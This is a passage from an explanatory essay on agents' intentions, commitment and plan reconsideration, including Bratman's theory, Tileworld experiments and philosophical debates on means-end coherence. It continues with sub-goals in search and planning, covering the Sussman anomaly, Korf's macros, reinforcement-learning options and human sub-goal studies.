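2. **Looking for opportunities.** Changes in the world can suggest options that serve none of its current plans. A friend might invite it to lunch across town, or the school might ring to say that the child is ill.
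3. **Filtering.** The agent checks each option against its plans. If the library is open only during the lecture, borrowing the book drops out. So does lunch across town if it would overlap with the lecture.
4. **Overriding the filter.** Meanwhile, the agent checks each option against a list of conditions that justify reopening a plan. The call from the school meets one of them, but the lunch invitation does not.
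5. **Deliberation.** The agent weighs the options that remain and adopts one as an intention, which becomes part of its plans. If an option got through by override, the agent weighs it against the plan it would displace. It may decide to keep the plan.

The filter is worth having only if it takes less work than deliberation. It could, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Such a filter would mistakenly let through a plan to buy a book with cash the agent is going to spend at lunch, and it might block a phone call the agent could easily make on the train. Bratman and colleagues call filters "leaky" when they let through incompatible options and "clogged" when they block compatible ones. Both kinds can still be useful if they save enough work.

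Some philosophers object that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that even if this is true, an intention does a different job from an ordinary desire, which is reason enough for an agent's designer to treat the two separately.

### When reconsidering pays

The override has to respond to the right things. An agent that reconsiders its plans after every surprise gets little benefit from having them, and an agent that never reconsiders will carry on when it should stop. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She sets out to fix a dead screen, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and takes a new tube with her. They imagine six things that could happen when she arrives:

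| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, she saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, she only lost time |
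| A spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | Ignores it | Yes |
| A spare tube slightly better than hers, and easy to compare | Ignores it | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A spare tube slightly better than hers, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Ignores it | Yes |

"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls the robot Rosie cautious when she reconsiders her plan and bold when she doesn't. In one case she boldly uses the worse of two tubes, though she would have chosen the other if she had thought about it. The better tube wasn't worth the time and effort of thinking, so her designer has no reason to regret that she didn't reconsider.

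No designer can make Rosie get all six cases right. If an override responded exactly when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, she wouldn't need to reconsider, because she could just switch to the new option whenever it responded. So she needs a rule that works well on average. Suppose comparing two repairs takes ten minutes, and one comparison in four saves her half an hour. Comparing then saves seven and a half minutes on average, which is less than it takes, so she should stick to her plan. If a successful comparison saved an hour, the average saving would be fifteen minutes and she should compare.

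Bratman thinks that people mostly don't decide whether to reconsider a commitment. They have habits of reconsidering in some circumstances and not in others. On his view, a person who carries on without reconsidering is rational if she does so from a habit that is reasonable for her to have, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have served her better.

### Testing commitment in Tileworld

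Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for testing such rules and presented it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and pushes tiles into holes to earn points. While the agent is thinking and moving, holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets.

The agent has to decide which hole to fill next. One of its methods for doing so estimates the value of a hole $h$ that takes $n$ tiles as

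$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{d(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,d(h,t_i)}$$

where $d(a,h)$ is the distance from the agent to the hole and $d(h,t_i)$ is the distance from the hole to tile $i$. Take a hole worth 60 points that is 5 steps from the agent and needs two tiles, which lie 2 and 3 steps from the hole. Its value is 60/(5 + 4 + 6) = 4. A hole worth 80 points that is 10 steps away, with tiles at 5 and 10 steps, has a value of 80/(10 + 10 + 20) = 2. The agent should go for the smaller prize.

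The override uses a simpler test, reopening the decision only if a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, an agent on its way to a 50-point hole ignores a new one worth 60 but stops to consider one worth 80. The experimenter can make the agent more or less committed by changing the margin.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld and a different, time-based rule for when to reconsider. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a bold agent didn't reconsider until it finished what it was doing, and an agent in between reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it didn't waste time reopening decisions, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

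Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* followed with a larger experiment in an extended Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. The experiment compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination (7,854 in total), each lasting 80,000 ticks. The least committed agent interrupted its work to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan.

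More committed agents tended to score higher. The difference between the most and least committed agents was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change from 3 to 50 on Pollack's scale. It was clearest at a rate of 20, where the t-statistic (a measure of the difference relative to the variation between trials) was 7.0. At the slowest rate, 1, the t-statistic was only 1.1, because scores varied widely and an agent could sometimes complete every task whatever its strategy. At the fastest rate, 60, it was 0.7, because both agents failed at nearly everything.

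Pollack explains why the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In a faster world, more options appear and the agent has less time to deal with them, so reconsidering hurts it more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one. The advantage of commitment grew while the first effect was stronger and shrank as the second caught up. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed no longer helped, and making it less committed no longer hurt.

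Pollack presents her results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but the two sets of results seem to differ for very fast worlds. Her most committed agent did at least as well as her least committed one at every speed she tried. This may be because her agents could override the filter when something important came up, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent had to finish what it was doing first. Their fast world may also have been faster than hers. Both experiments support the view that commitment can benefit an agent overall even though it sometimes leads to a worse choice. Neither shows how much commitment a person needs, because Tileworld is deliberately artificial and its agents can see every hole on the board.

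### What should reopen a decision?

Comparing points works in Tileworld because the agent always knows how many points a hole is worth. Even there, the rule can fail if the agent's aim changes slightly. Suppose an agent has 90 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible and is heading for a distant hole worth 30. A hole worth 10 then opens beside the agent. Filling it would bring the agent to 100 at once, but an override that compares points wouldn't be triggered, because 10 is less than 30. Cariani uses a case like this to argue that a general agent needs a better rule.

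He considers having the agent compare how desirable the two options are overall. This would handle the case, but working out how desirable each option is overall is the purpose of deliberation. The override would then take almost as much work as it is meant to save.

Other researchers treat reconsidering as an action and have the agent estimate whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Cariani describes one such rule for Tileworld. The agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is smaller than its distance from the hole it is heading for. If the average distance is 12 and the target is 6 steps away, the agent carries on after one new hole, since 12 is more than 6, but reconsiders after three, since 12 divided by 3 is only 4. Cariani objects that the rule ignores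 how much the holes are worth and whether the new ones are nearby. He also doubts that such a rough test counts as reasoning about reasoning.

He himself proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in at least one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. A traveller on her way to a Broadway musical might reconsider when she hears that a favourite singer is performing near her home, before working out what cancelling the trip would involve. This override takes little effort and is less dependent on a particular task, but the designer still has to decide which respects the agent should check and how much value is enough.

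### Why a failed plan is not a failed goal

Reconsidering a goal may lead an agent to drop it, so a designer also needs rules for when dropping it is justified. Such rules are central to the account of commitment in Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), which describes how committed an agent is to a goal by stating the conditions under which the agent can give it up.

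Many of the programs that grew out of Bratman's theory could not apply such conditions, because they stored a goal only as a trigger for certain plans. This let them respond quickly, but they had no description of what the plans were meant to achieve. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, therefore proposed writing each goal in three parts:

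$$\text{Goal}(s, P, f)$$

Here $s$ is the condition that counts as success, $P$ is a set of plans for achieving it, and $f$ is a condition that justifies giving up. If $s$ or $f$ already holds, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it starts a suitable plan from $P$ and stops as soon as either condition becomes true. If the plan ends with neither true, the agent tries again.

They illustrate this with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and then onto the table. Once it is on the chair, someone moves the chair too far from the table. The plan has failed, but the cat still wants food, so it makes a new plan to reach the table via a shelf. On the shelf it happens to find food, so it stops and eats, having achieved its goal without completing the new plan. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have carried out its original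 plan perfectly and found an empty table.

Winikoff and colleagues require a rational agent to know its goals, keep them consistent with one another and not drop them without good reason. It should drop a goal that it has achieved, and normally one that has become impossible. They call persisting until one of these happens "open-minded commitment". This policy can make an agent very stubborn. For example, a cat would never stop looking for food as long as it might still find some. But the designer can choose a different failure condition $f$, such as "ten minutes have passed". The agent also has to judge success and failure by its own beliefs, so a cat that wrongly concludes there is no food will give up too soon.

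Bratman and colleagues treat an abandoned plan similarly. If the plan was a means to something the agent still intends, the larger plan now has a gap, and the agent must look for another means. Otherwise, the desire behind the abandoned plan may survive and lead to a new plan when an opportunity arises.

### Do agents settle on a goal before they plan for it?

In Bratman's theory, forming an intention ends deliberation about whether to pursue an end and starts reasoning about the means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a short conference paper from 2026, disputes this order and argues that an agent chooses ends and means at the same time. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions, as agents do in some forms of reinforcement learning. Such an agent decides what to pursue by simulating ways of getting it.

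The evidence comes from experiments where people make two choices in a row, and the first affects the options for the second. Suppose the left door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise, while the right door has the opposite odds. Room A contains $10 and room B contains nothing, so the left door is worth $7 on average and the right door $3. If someone puts $30 in room B, the left door becomes worth $16 and the right door $24. A person who learns this and switches to the right door has planned ahead, because she changed her first choice to suit the new prize. People's choices in such tasks often reflect both the odds and the later rewards.

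The critique is right that people don't always choose an end before thinking about the means. The cat owner had to know what moving the sofa would involve before she could tell whether getting the cat out was worthwhile. But Bratman can accept this. An intention to buy a book ends deliberation about whether to buy it, and the agent still deliberates about shops, routes and methods of payment. She can simulate each of these, and if they are all too expensive, she can reopen the question of whether to buy the book. His theory does rule out re-simulating the alternatives to buying the book every time she thinks about how to get to the shop.

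The people in these experiments choose between a few options they are given, but an agent planning a whole week can't simulate everything. A settled intention is one way to restrict what it simulates. In the conference paper, agents can simulate at different levels of detail, such as by treating "get a drink" as a single step instead of a series of arm movements. Each simulation then takes less computation, but the agent still has to decide which questions to treat as settled.

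Commitment can also fit into the mathematics that the critics favour. In *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, van Zee and Icard model Tileworld as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, and give the agent strategies for deciding when to reconsider its intentions. Other researchers have found that solving such a model completely works better than using a program built on intentions, when a computer can find the complete solution. But programs built on intentions can handle larger problems, and they even beat approximate solutions on some small ones, including a simplified Tileworld. So the critique is a good reason to reject a strict sequence of ends first and means second, but a much weaker reason to think that agents could do without commitment.

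### Can it be rational to intend two things that cannot both happen?

Some philosophers have also challenged Bratman's demand for consistency, arguing in 2018 that an agent can be rational even though her intentions conflict. In their example, Britney enters a shop that offers a gamble. If she takes it, she is certain to win either a doughnut or a cookie, but never both. If she declines, she gets nothing. She intends to get the doughnut and also intends to get the cookie. These intentions are inconsistent, but both favour gambling.

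The reverse can also happen. Ann has one dollar, which will buy broccoli or cauliflower but not both. For the same dollar, the shopkeeper offers her a gamble in which she wins either both vegetables or nothing. Ann intends to get the broccoli, to get the cauliflower and to get both. She could achieve all three by winning the gamble, so her intentions are consistent. But the only way to be sure of either vegetable is to buy it, and the only way to get both is to gamble. Whatever she does, she fails to do the best thing for at least one of her intentions.

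These philosophers would replace consistency with a demand they call practical consistency, which requires that at least one available action be best with respect to every intention the agent has. Britney meets this demand and Ann does not. The philosophers prove that the two demands differ only when an intention's success depends on something outside the agent's control, such as the result of a gamble, as well as on what she does.

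A defender of Bratman could therefore say that Britney intends only to gamble and hopes for each prize. But Bratman himself wants to count "I intend that we paint the house" as an intention, although its success depends on someone else, so he can't restrict intentions to the agent's own actions.

He has a better answer, which is that people rely on their intentions when they make further plans. The 2018 argument considers only a single moment of choice. Suppose Britney intends to give the doughnut to her son and the cookie to her daughter. If she treats both as settled, she will buy nothing else for them, and one child is certain to go without. She should plan on having one treat and decide later who gets it. Practical consistency may be enough for choosing her next action, but to base later plans on her intentions, she needs them to be able to succeed together.

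### Does intending an end give a reason to take the means?

Means-end coherence is harder to justify than it first appears. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. The obvious explanation is that her intention to buy the car gave her a reason to make an offer, which she is ignoring.

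If intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, a man who decided to poison an innocent person would then have a reason to buy poison. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, because the man would have created the reason simply by making up his mind. It doesn't help to say that the reason is weak and that the victim's life outweighs it. Raz thinks the man has no reason at all to buy poison, and Bratman agrees that intentions do not by themselves provide reasons.

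Raz argues that reasons for taking means come from the value of what they make possible. A mother whose only goal is her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, because she has a reason to feed him. Similarly, someone who could see either of two equally good films tonight has a reason to buy a ticket for either. If she decides on the first film and buys a ticket, she has more reason to see that one, but this may be because she has the ticket and not because she made a decision.

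On this view, the woman with the car still seems irrational, and Raz has to explain why. One explanation, from the philosophers John Broome and R. Jay Wallace, reads the norm as a demand for coherence. Let $E$ mean that she intends the end, $M$ that she takes the necessary means and $O$ that she ought to make something true. They accept the formula on the left but deny that it leads to the one on the right:

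$$O(E \rightarrow M) \qquad\qquad E \rightarrow O(M)$$

Under the formula on the left, she must not intend the end while failing to take the means. She can comply by making an offer or by giving up on buying the car. The would-be poisoner can comply by giving up the murder, so the formula doesn't determine whether he ought to buy poison.

Raz concedes that this blocks the conclusion that the man ought to buy poison, but he thinks a weaker version of the problem remains. If the man has a reason to comply with the demand, and buying poison is one way to comply, then he has a reason to buy poison, which is still an unwanted conclusion.

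Raz's step from a reason to comply to a reason for each way of complying has awkward consequences of its own. Suppose a secretary has a reason to post a letter. If she posts it, she also does what "post it or burn it" requires, so she might seem to have a reason to post it or burn it. By Raz's step, she would then have a reason to burn it. Raz avoids this by denying that a reason to post the letter is also a reason to post it or burn it. A defender of coherence can instead deny that a reason to avoid a bad combination supports every way of avoiding it. She can also say that the demand for coherence is a standard of rationality and not a reason for action, but then she needs to explain why anyone should care about meeting it.

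Wallace's explanation is that the woman's beliefs conflict. He assumes that a person can intend something only if she believes it possible. The woman believes that she can buy the car, that she can buy it only if she intends to make an offer, and that she doesn't intend to make one. Raz replies that her mistaken belief does very little harm. People who think they can do something impossible usually waste effort on it, but she isn't making any effort. He also denies that people have a reason to get rid of contradictions in themselves. People who find one learn that at least one of their beliefs is false, but not which, and they might give up a true one.

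Raz's own explanation is that the woman's ability to act on her aims isn't working properly, which he calls an executive defect. The would-be poisoner who forgets to buy poison has the same defect, even though the result is good. Like Bratman, Raz locates the fault in how the agent thinks, not in the result. He concludes that philosophers are wrong to believe in a distinctive kind of reason or rationality concerned with means. He groups the failures they describe this way with dithering, pig-headedness and constantly changing one's mind, which also make people less effective as agents.

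This still leaves unclear why an agent should meet the demand when violating it would do no harm. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that the general usefulness of planning is not a complete answer. He adds that consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself. One could say that the woman with the car isn't really directing her own life on this matter, because what she has decided conflicts with what she is prepared to do.

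Bratman better explains why the demand for coherence matters to the person subject to it, since most people want to run their own lives. But if the poisoner has a reason to govern himself, and needs coherence to do so, Raz can ask again whether this gives him a reason to buy poison. The reply has to be that he could govern himself just as well by giving up the murder, so he has a reason to be coherent but not a reason to buy poison. That seems right, but it requires rejecting Raz's inference from a reason to comply with the demand to a reason for each way of complying.

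Raz thinks a goal can add to a person's reasons when the goal is worthwhile. For example, someone might choose stamp collecting from several equally good hobbies and later have a chance to buy a rare stamp. Buying it would be pointless for most people, but the collector can treat its place in his collection as a reason to buy it, even though he could just as reasonably have taken up the piano.

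## When do sub-goals make planning easier, and when do they mislead?

An agent committed to a goal still has to search for a plan to reach it, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. Sub-goals can help by dividing one long search into several short ones. But some sub-goals make the search longer, and others lead the agent to do work it later has to undo.

### How much searching sub-goals can save

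Suppose a woman has forgotten the six-digit code to her safe. Each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so she may have to try all 1,000,000 codes. Now suppose the safe clicks each time she gets the next two digits right. She needs at most 100 tries for each pair, or 300 in total. The first two clicks mark sub-goals, and the third marks the goal itself, because the safe opens.

More generally, an agent with $b$ choices at each step and a plan of $d$ steps may have to examine $b^d$ sequences if it searches blindly. Suppose $k$ evenly spaced sub-goals, counting the final goal as the last, divide the plan into stretches of $d/k$ steps. The agent then has to examine at most

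$$k \times b^{d/k}$$

sequences. Without the clicks, the woman has to try every first pair with every second pair and every third pair, so the hundreds multiply. With the clicks, she can leave a correct pair alone and move on, so the hundreds only add up.

The longest stretch without a click accounts for most of the tries. If the safe clicked after the first digit, after the second digit and then not again until it opened, she would need up to 10 + 10 + 10,000 = 10,020 tries. With the same number of clicks evenly spaced, she would need up to 300.

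If the gap between sub-goals stays the same, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. A twelve-digit safe that clicks after each correct pair takes at most 600 tries, twice as many as the six-digit one. Without clicks, it could take a trillion. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* derives a similar result for programs that solve a simplified version of a problem first and then fill in the details. Under certain assumptions, the space they search grows linearly with the length of the solution instead of exponentially.

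Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, made the same calculation for a search with ten choices at each of twenty steps. Four well-placed intermediate results, which he called "islands", reduce the search from $10^{20}$ trials to about 50,000. He added that looking for islands would be worthwhile even if the planner failed a million times before finding good ones. If each failure also took 50,000 trials, the total would be about $5 \times 10^{10}$, still only one two-billionth of the trials in the blind search.

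### What the calculation takes for granted

The clicks are unusually good sub-goals. The woman can tell when she has reached one, she can always reach the next, each is on the way to opening the safe, and she never has to change a pair she got right. Real planners seldom have all of this. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* derives the reduction from exponential to linear search, but also notes that its assumptions are hard to guarantee in general.

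Sub-goals save work only if the agent can find and recognise them with less effort than searching without them would take, and recognising them can be hard. In principle, the ideal sub-goal would always be "get one move closer to the goal", since each one would take a single step to reach. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, considers this idea for Rubik's Cube and points out that no one has a way to tell whether a move meets this sub-goal without searching blindly or storing the answer for every arrangement of the puzzle.

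A sub-goal may also be out of reach. A blind search for it might then go through every possibility before failing, or never end.

A sub-goal that the agent can reach but that lies in the wrong direction can make it search more than it would with no sub-goal. Suppose a traveller has ten choices at each step and a destination six steps away. If two stops along the way divide the trip into three stretches of two steps, and she plans each stretch separately, she examines at most 300 sequences. If the first stop is instead so far off the route that it is six steps from her start and six from the second stop, she examines up to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 100 sequences. That is about twice as many as with no stops, and her journey takes fourteen steps instead of six.

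Yet a small detour can be worthwhile if it makes the route easier to follow. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", which mountaineers use in poor visibility. Suppose a hiker in fog wants to reach a bridge over a river, and she could drift up to 300 metres to either side on the way. If she heads straight for the bridge and reaches the river without seeing it, she won't know whether to turn left or right. If she aims 400 metres to the left of the bridge, she knows to turn right when she reaches the water. Her sub-goal, the riverbank to the left of the bridge, isn't on the shortest route, but she needs much less information to get there and then find the bridge.

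### The Sussman anomaly

Even sub-goals that are part of the goal can interfere with each other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a block-stacking problem named after the AI researcher Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

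It seems natural to treat "A on B" and "B on C" as two sub-goals and to finish one before starting the other. Suppose that the agent does this and, whenever it breaks a finished sub-goal, goes back to repair it:

| Approach | Moves | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Finish "A on B" first | C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Finish "B on C" first | B onto C, B to the table, C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
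| Mix the two | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The agent has to undo whichever sub-goal it finishes first. If it puts A on B first, it can't pick up B to put it on C. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of a pile of three, because C is still on A. The best plan starts work on "A on B" by taking C off A, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

Sussman's program HACKER dealt with such problems by planning for each sub-goal as if it were independent, then correcting the conflicts. Several researchers followed with programs that could rearrange the steps of the separate plans, as in the best plan in the table. Korf objects that most of these programs could reorder steps but not add new ones to deal with a conflict. He also thinks they work only when the sub-goals are nearly independent.

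In his view, the trouble comes from the choice of sub-goals, not from the blocks themselves. The original list left out the tower's base. If the agent adds the sub-goal "C on the table" and builds from the bottom up, it puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without having to undo anything.

The extra sub-goal helps because "B on C" is true in two situations. In one, C is on the table and the agent needs only one more move. In the other, C is on A and the agent has to take the pile apart. With only the original sub-goal, an agent that wants to meet it as quickly as possible will choose the second situation, which takes one move to reach instead of two.

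### When an agent can finish one sub-goal at a time

Korf calls a set of sub-goals serializable if the agent can reach them in some order without ever having to undo one it has already reached. In practice, the agent must also reach each sub-goal in a way that lets it reach the rest without undoing that one, which it failed to do when it put B on C too early.

Whether sub-goals help or mislead can depend on the order in which they are pursued. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, she can place the largest in four moves, the middle one in two more and the smallest in one more. Once a disc is in place she can leave it there, and the seven moves are the fewest possible. But if she starts by placing the smallest disc, she has to take it off again before she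 can put the largest one underneath.

The obvious sub-goals for Rubik's Cube are to get each piece into place, but no order lets a solver finish them one by one without disturbing earlier ones. After someone solves one side, for example, their next few moves break it up. According to Korf, every published solution he knew of broke finished sub-goals at least temporarily. He also tested four estimates of distance to the solution, the kind of estimate that guides A*, on the smaller 2×2×2 cube. One was the number of pieces in the right place. The cube's arrangements are 8.76 moves from the solution on average, and those that scored better on his estimates were no closer than the others. The ones that looked nearly solved were further away than average.

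Korf gave his program "macros", which are fixed sequences of moves. A macro may disturb pieces already in place, but by the time it ends it has put them all back and placed one more. The program can then work through its sub-goals in order, provided it checks them only between macros.

The program needs few macros. Suppose the player holds one corner of the small cube still. The next corner could be in any of seven places and turned in any of three ways, which makes 21 cases. Once that corner is right, the next has 18 cases, and the ones after it have 15, 12, 9 and 6. The last corner is then right automatically. Multiplying these numbers gives the cube's 3,674,160 possible arrangements, but adding them gives only 81. The program needs at most one macro for each of these 81 cases, and none when the corner is already right.

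The program could learn all its macros in about the time it would take to solve one scrambled puzzle without them, so learning them saves time if it has many puzzles to solve. But macros make the solutions longer. Korf proved that a solution built from macros takes at most the number of moves in the shortest solution multiplied by the number of sub-goals. With six sub-goals, the program might take up to 66 moves to solve a cube that could be solved in 11.

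### How a program can find its own sub-goals

Reinforcement learning has a more flexible version of the macro, called an option. An option has a rule for where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts and a rule for when to stop. For a robot, "go to the kitchen door" could be an option. It works from anywhere in the kitchen and ends at the door, but the steps depend on where the robot is standing. With options like this, the robot can plan which doors to go to instead of planning every step.

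Options can speed up value iteration, a common planning method. The agent estimates how good each position is and repeatedly updates each estimate using those for the positions it could reach next. Suppose a robot is in a corridor, twelve squares from its charger. Information about the charger spreads one square per round of updates, so it reaches the robot after twelve rounds. Suppose the robot also has an option that takes it to a doorway halfway along. The doorway's estimate is correct after six rounds, and in the seventh, every square in the half farther from the charger can be updated directly from it. An option that went straight to the charger would need only one round, but creating it would require already having solved the problem.

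Choosing the options is itself a hard problem. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018), a paper led by Yuu Jinnai, proves that finding the smallest set that brings the number of rounds below a given limit is NP-hard, even when the result of every action is certain. This means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no efficient method can even guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice or a hundred times. Choosing a given number of options to make planning as fast as possible is also NP-hard. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of this field, so is choosing options to reduce the average planning time over many tasks.

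These results apply to the hardest cases, which an agent might never meet. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that no method can efficiently find the right options for every problem, but that some method might for a well-chosen class of problems. In simple experiments, approximate methods found options that sped up planning almost as much as the best possible ones.

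The drawback of adding an option is that the agent has one more thing to consider at every step. Suppose an agent has ten actions and needs six steps to reach its goal, so it may have to examine $10^6$, or one million, sequences. If it receives ten options and two of them in a row would take it to the goal, it has to examine only $20^2 = 400$ sequences. If none of the options leads anywhere useful, it may have to examine $20^6$, or 64 million.

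Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, look for options that let an agent do well by combining only a few of them, with few to choose from at each decision. They tested their method on a version of a standard problem with four connected rooms. The options it found seemed to lead to the entrances of the rooms, and planning with them took as little computation as planning with two human-designed options.

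Whether a sub-goal helps also depends on how the agent searches. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated several ways of finding a route across a small grid. A sub-goal at the midpoint saved work for two systematic methods, which checked short routes before longer ones. It added work for an agent that wandered at random, because the agent had to find the midpoint before it could start looking for the goal, which it would often have reached without passing through the midpoint. They also cite earlier work for the point that badly chosen sub-goals can make a task harder.

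### Which sub-goals do people choose?

People seem to choose sensible sub-goals, even though they can't solve an NP-hard problem every time they plan a trip. In an experiment from Solway and colleagues' *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), ten people learned their way around an imaginary town by making deliveries. All routes between the two parts of the town went through one place, a bottleneck. When asked to mark the places along the shortest route in any order, participants tended to mark the bottleneck first.

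This fits the idea that people plan by sub-goals, but it doesn't show how they choose them, because almost every theory predicts that people will pick an obvious bottleneck. Correa and colleagues therefore used more varied maps to test the theory that people choose sub-goals to save themselves thinking.

They give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office, a route she rarely takes. She could work out the best route directly, or head for a café she knows well and go on from there. Suppose the direct route takes 10 minutes to walk and 9 to work out, while the route via the café takes 12 minutes to walk and 4 to work out. Making the café a sub-goal is better, because it takes 16 minutes in total instead of 19, although she walks further.

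In the researchers' model, the value of being at a place $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_{z}\,\left[\,-\text{steps}(s,z) - \text{search}(s,z) + V(z)\,\right]$$

where $z$ is the next sub-goal or the goal itself, steps is the length of the route to $z$, and search is the time it takes to find that route. The value of the goal is zero. To judge a set of sub-goals, the model averages this value over all the trips someone might have to make. A café that is useful for many errands is therefore a better sub-goal than one that is perfect for a single trip.

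In their experiment, Correa and colleagues had each person learn one of 30 maps, drawn at random from a large collection. Each map had eight connected places. People learned their map by making 30 trips of at least two steps, mixed with shorter ones. The places appeared at random positions around a circle, so people couldn't judge distances by eye, and during a trip they saw only the connections from where they were. They then answered questions about ten trips, such as which place they would visit along the way and which they would set as a sub-goal. Finally, they said where they would like to be able to teleport. Of the 952 people who finished, Correa and colleagues analysed the 806 who had learned to get around efficiently.

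The researchers compared people's answers with several theories. Their own theory was the most accurate of those that explain sub-goals by what they are for, in a version where the agent checks all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on. It did better than theories in which people divide a map into regions or look for the most compact description of good routes.

But a simple rule of thumb predicted the answers even better. The rule is to choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, a property called "betweenness centrality". Suppose a town has four places on each side of a river and a single bridge. The shortest route between any of the 16 pairs of places on opposite sides crosses the bridge, so the bridge scores highly. The rule usually picks much the same sub-goals as the researchers' theory, so the researchers suggest that people may use something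 like it as a shortcut. The short trips had taken people to other places more often than the ones they named, and the number of visits predicted their answers less well, so they weren't simply naming the places they had visited most.

The evidence that people used these sub-goals is weaker. People who named sub-goals more often tended to have taken shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29), but good navigators might just be more likely to name them. When a trip had several equally short routes, people had gone through the place they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked a route at random. Correa and colleagues point out that minutes passed between the trips and the questions, which probably weakened the link. They had also told participants that setting sub-goals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which sub-goals people choose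 than about whether they would have used any without the suggestion.

The rule of thumb is hard to apply exactly because calculating betweenness requires knowing the shortest route between every pair of places, and the participants probably didn't work this out. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, suggest that practice may be enough without this calculation. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest routes on the same 30 maps and on 50 larger ones. When several routes were equally short, each appeared equally often in training. The networks still became slightly but consistently more likely to predict routes through central places, even on trips that weren't in their training. Networks trained to predict random routes didn't develop this preference.

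A habit learned this way can also mislead. Early in training, the networks sometimes put a central place on a route where it didn't belong. A commuter makes the same mistake if she changes trains at the central station when a local line would have taken her straight to her stop. Li and McClelland tested only networks, so their study gives a possible explanation of people's preferences but no direct evidence for it.

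### Can someone else's sub-goals help?

A computer that can predict where people's planning will fail might be able to suggest sub-goals that prevent the failure. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) tried this with a simulated farm on an alien planet. The player has 20 rounds to bring five quantities close to zero and keep them there by choosing how much of several costly resources to use. This is difficult because one quantity, Crowding, grows faster as it gets larger. If it started at 10 and grew by half each round, with nothing else affecting it, it would reach about 577 after ten rounds. At some point the player can no longer stop it.

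The researchers modelled the player as looking only one round ahead and always making the change that brings the farm closest to the goal in that round. Such a player has no special reason to deal with Crowding while it is small. They then used a computer to test thousands of possible sub-goals on these simulated players. The best sub-goal was to get Crowding to within 2 of zero, and another quantity, SpaceWorms, to within 6 of four, before working on the rest. The simulated players scored 0.696 on average with this sub-goal, compared with 0.069 without it.

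Real people gained much less. The researchers recruited 441 people online, and the 302 who passed a practice round went on to the main experiment. They gave the computed sub-goal to 150 of them and only the final goal to the other 152:

| Result | With the sub-goal | Without it | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| Share of people with a score above zero | 43.3% | 31.6% | 0.035 |
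| Resources used | 494 | 860 | 0.012 |

The $p$-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the sub-goal had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the sub-goal saved resources and helped more people score something, but the difference in average scores could easily be due to chance. Singhi and colleagues call their evidence mixed and point out that Crowding made scores vary so much that even a large effect would have been hard to detect.

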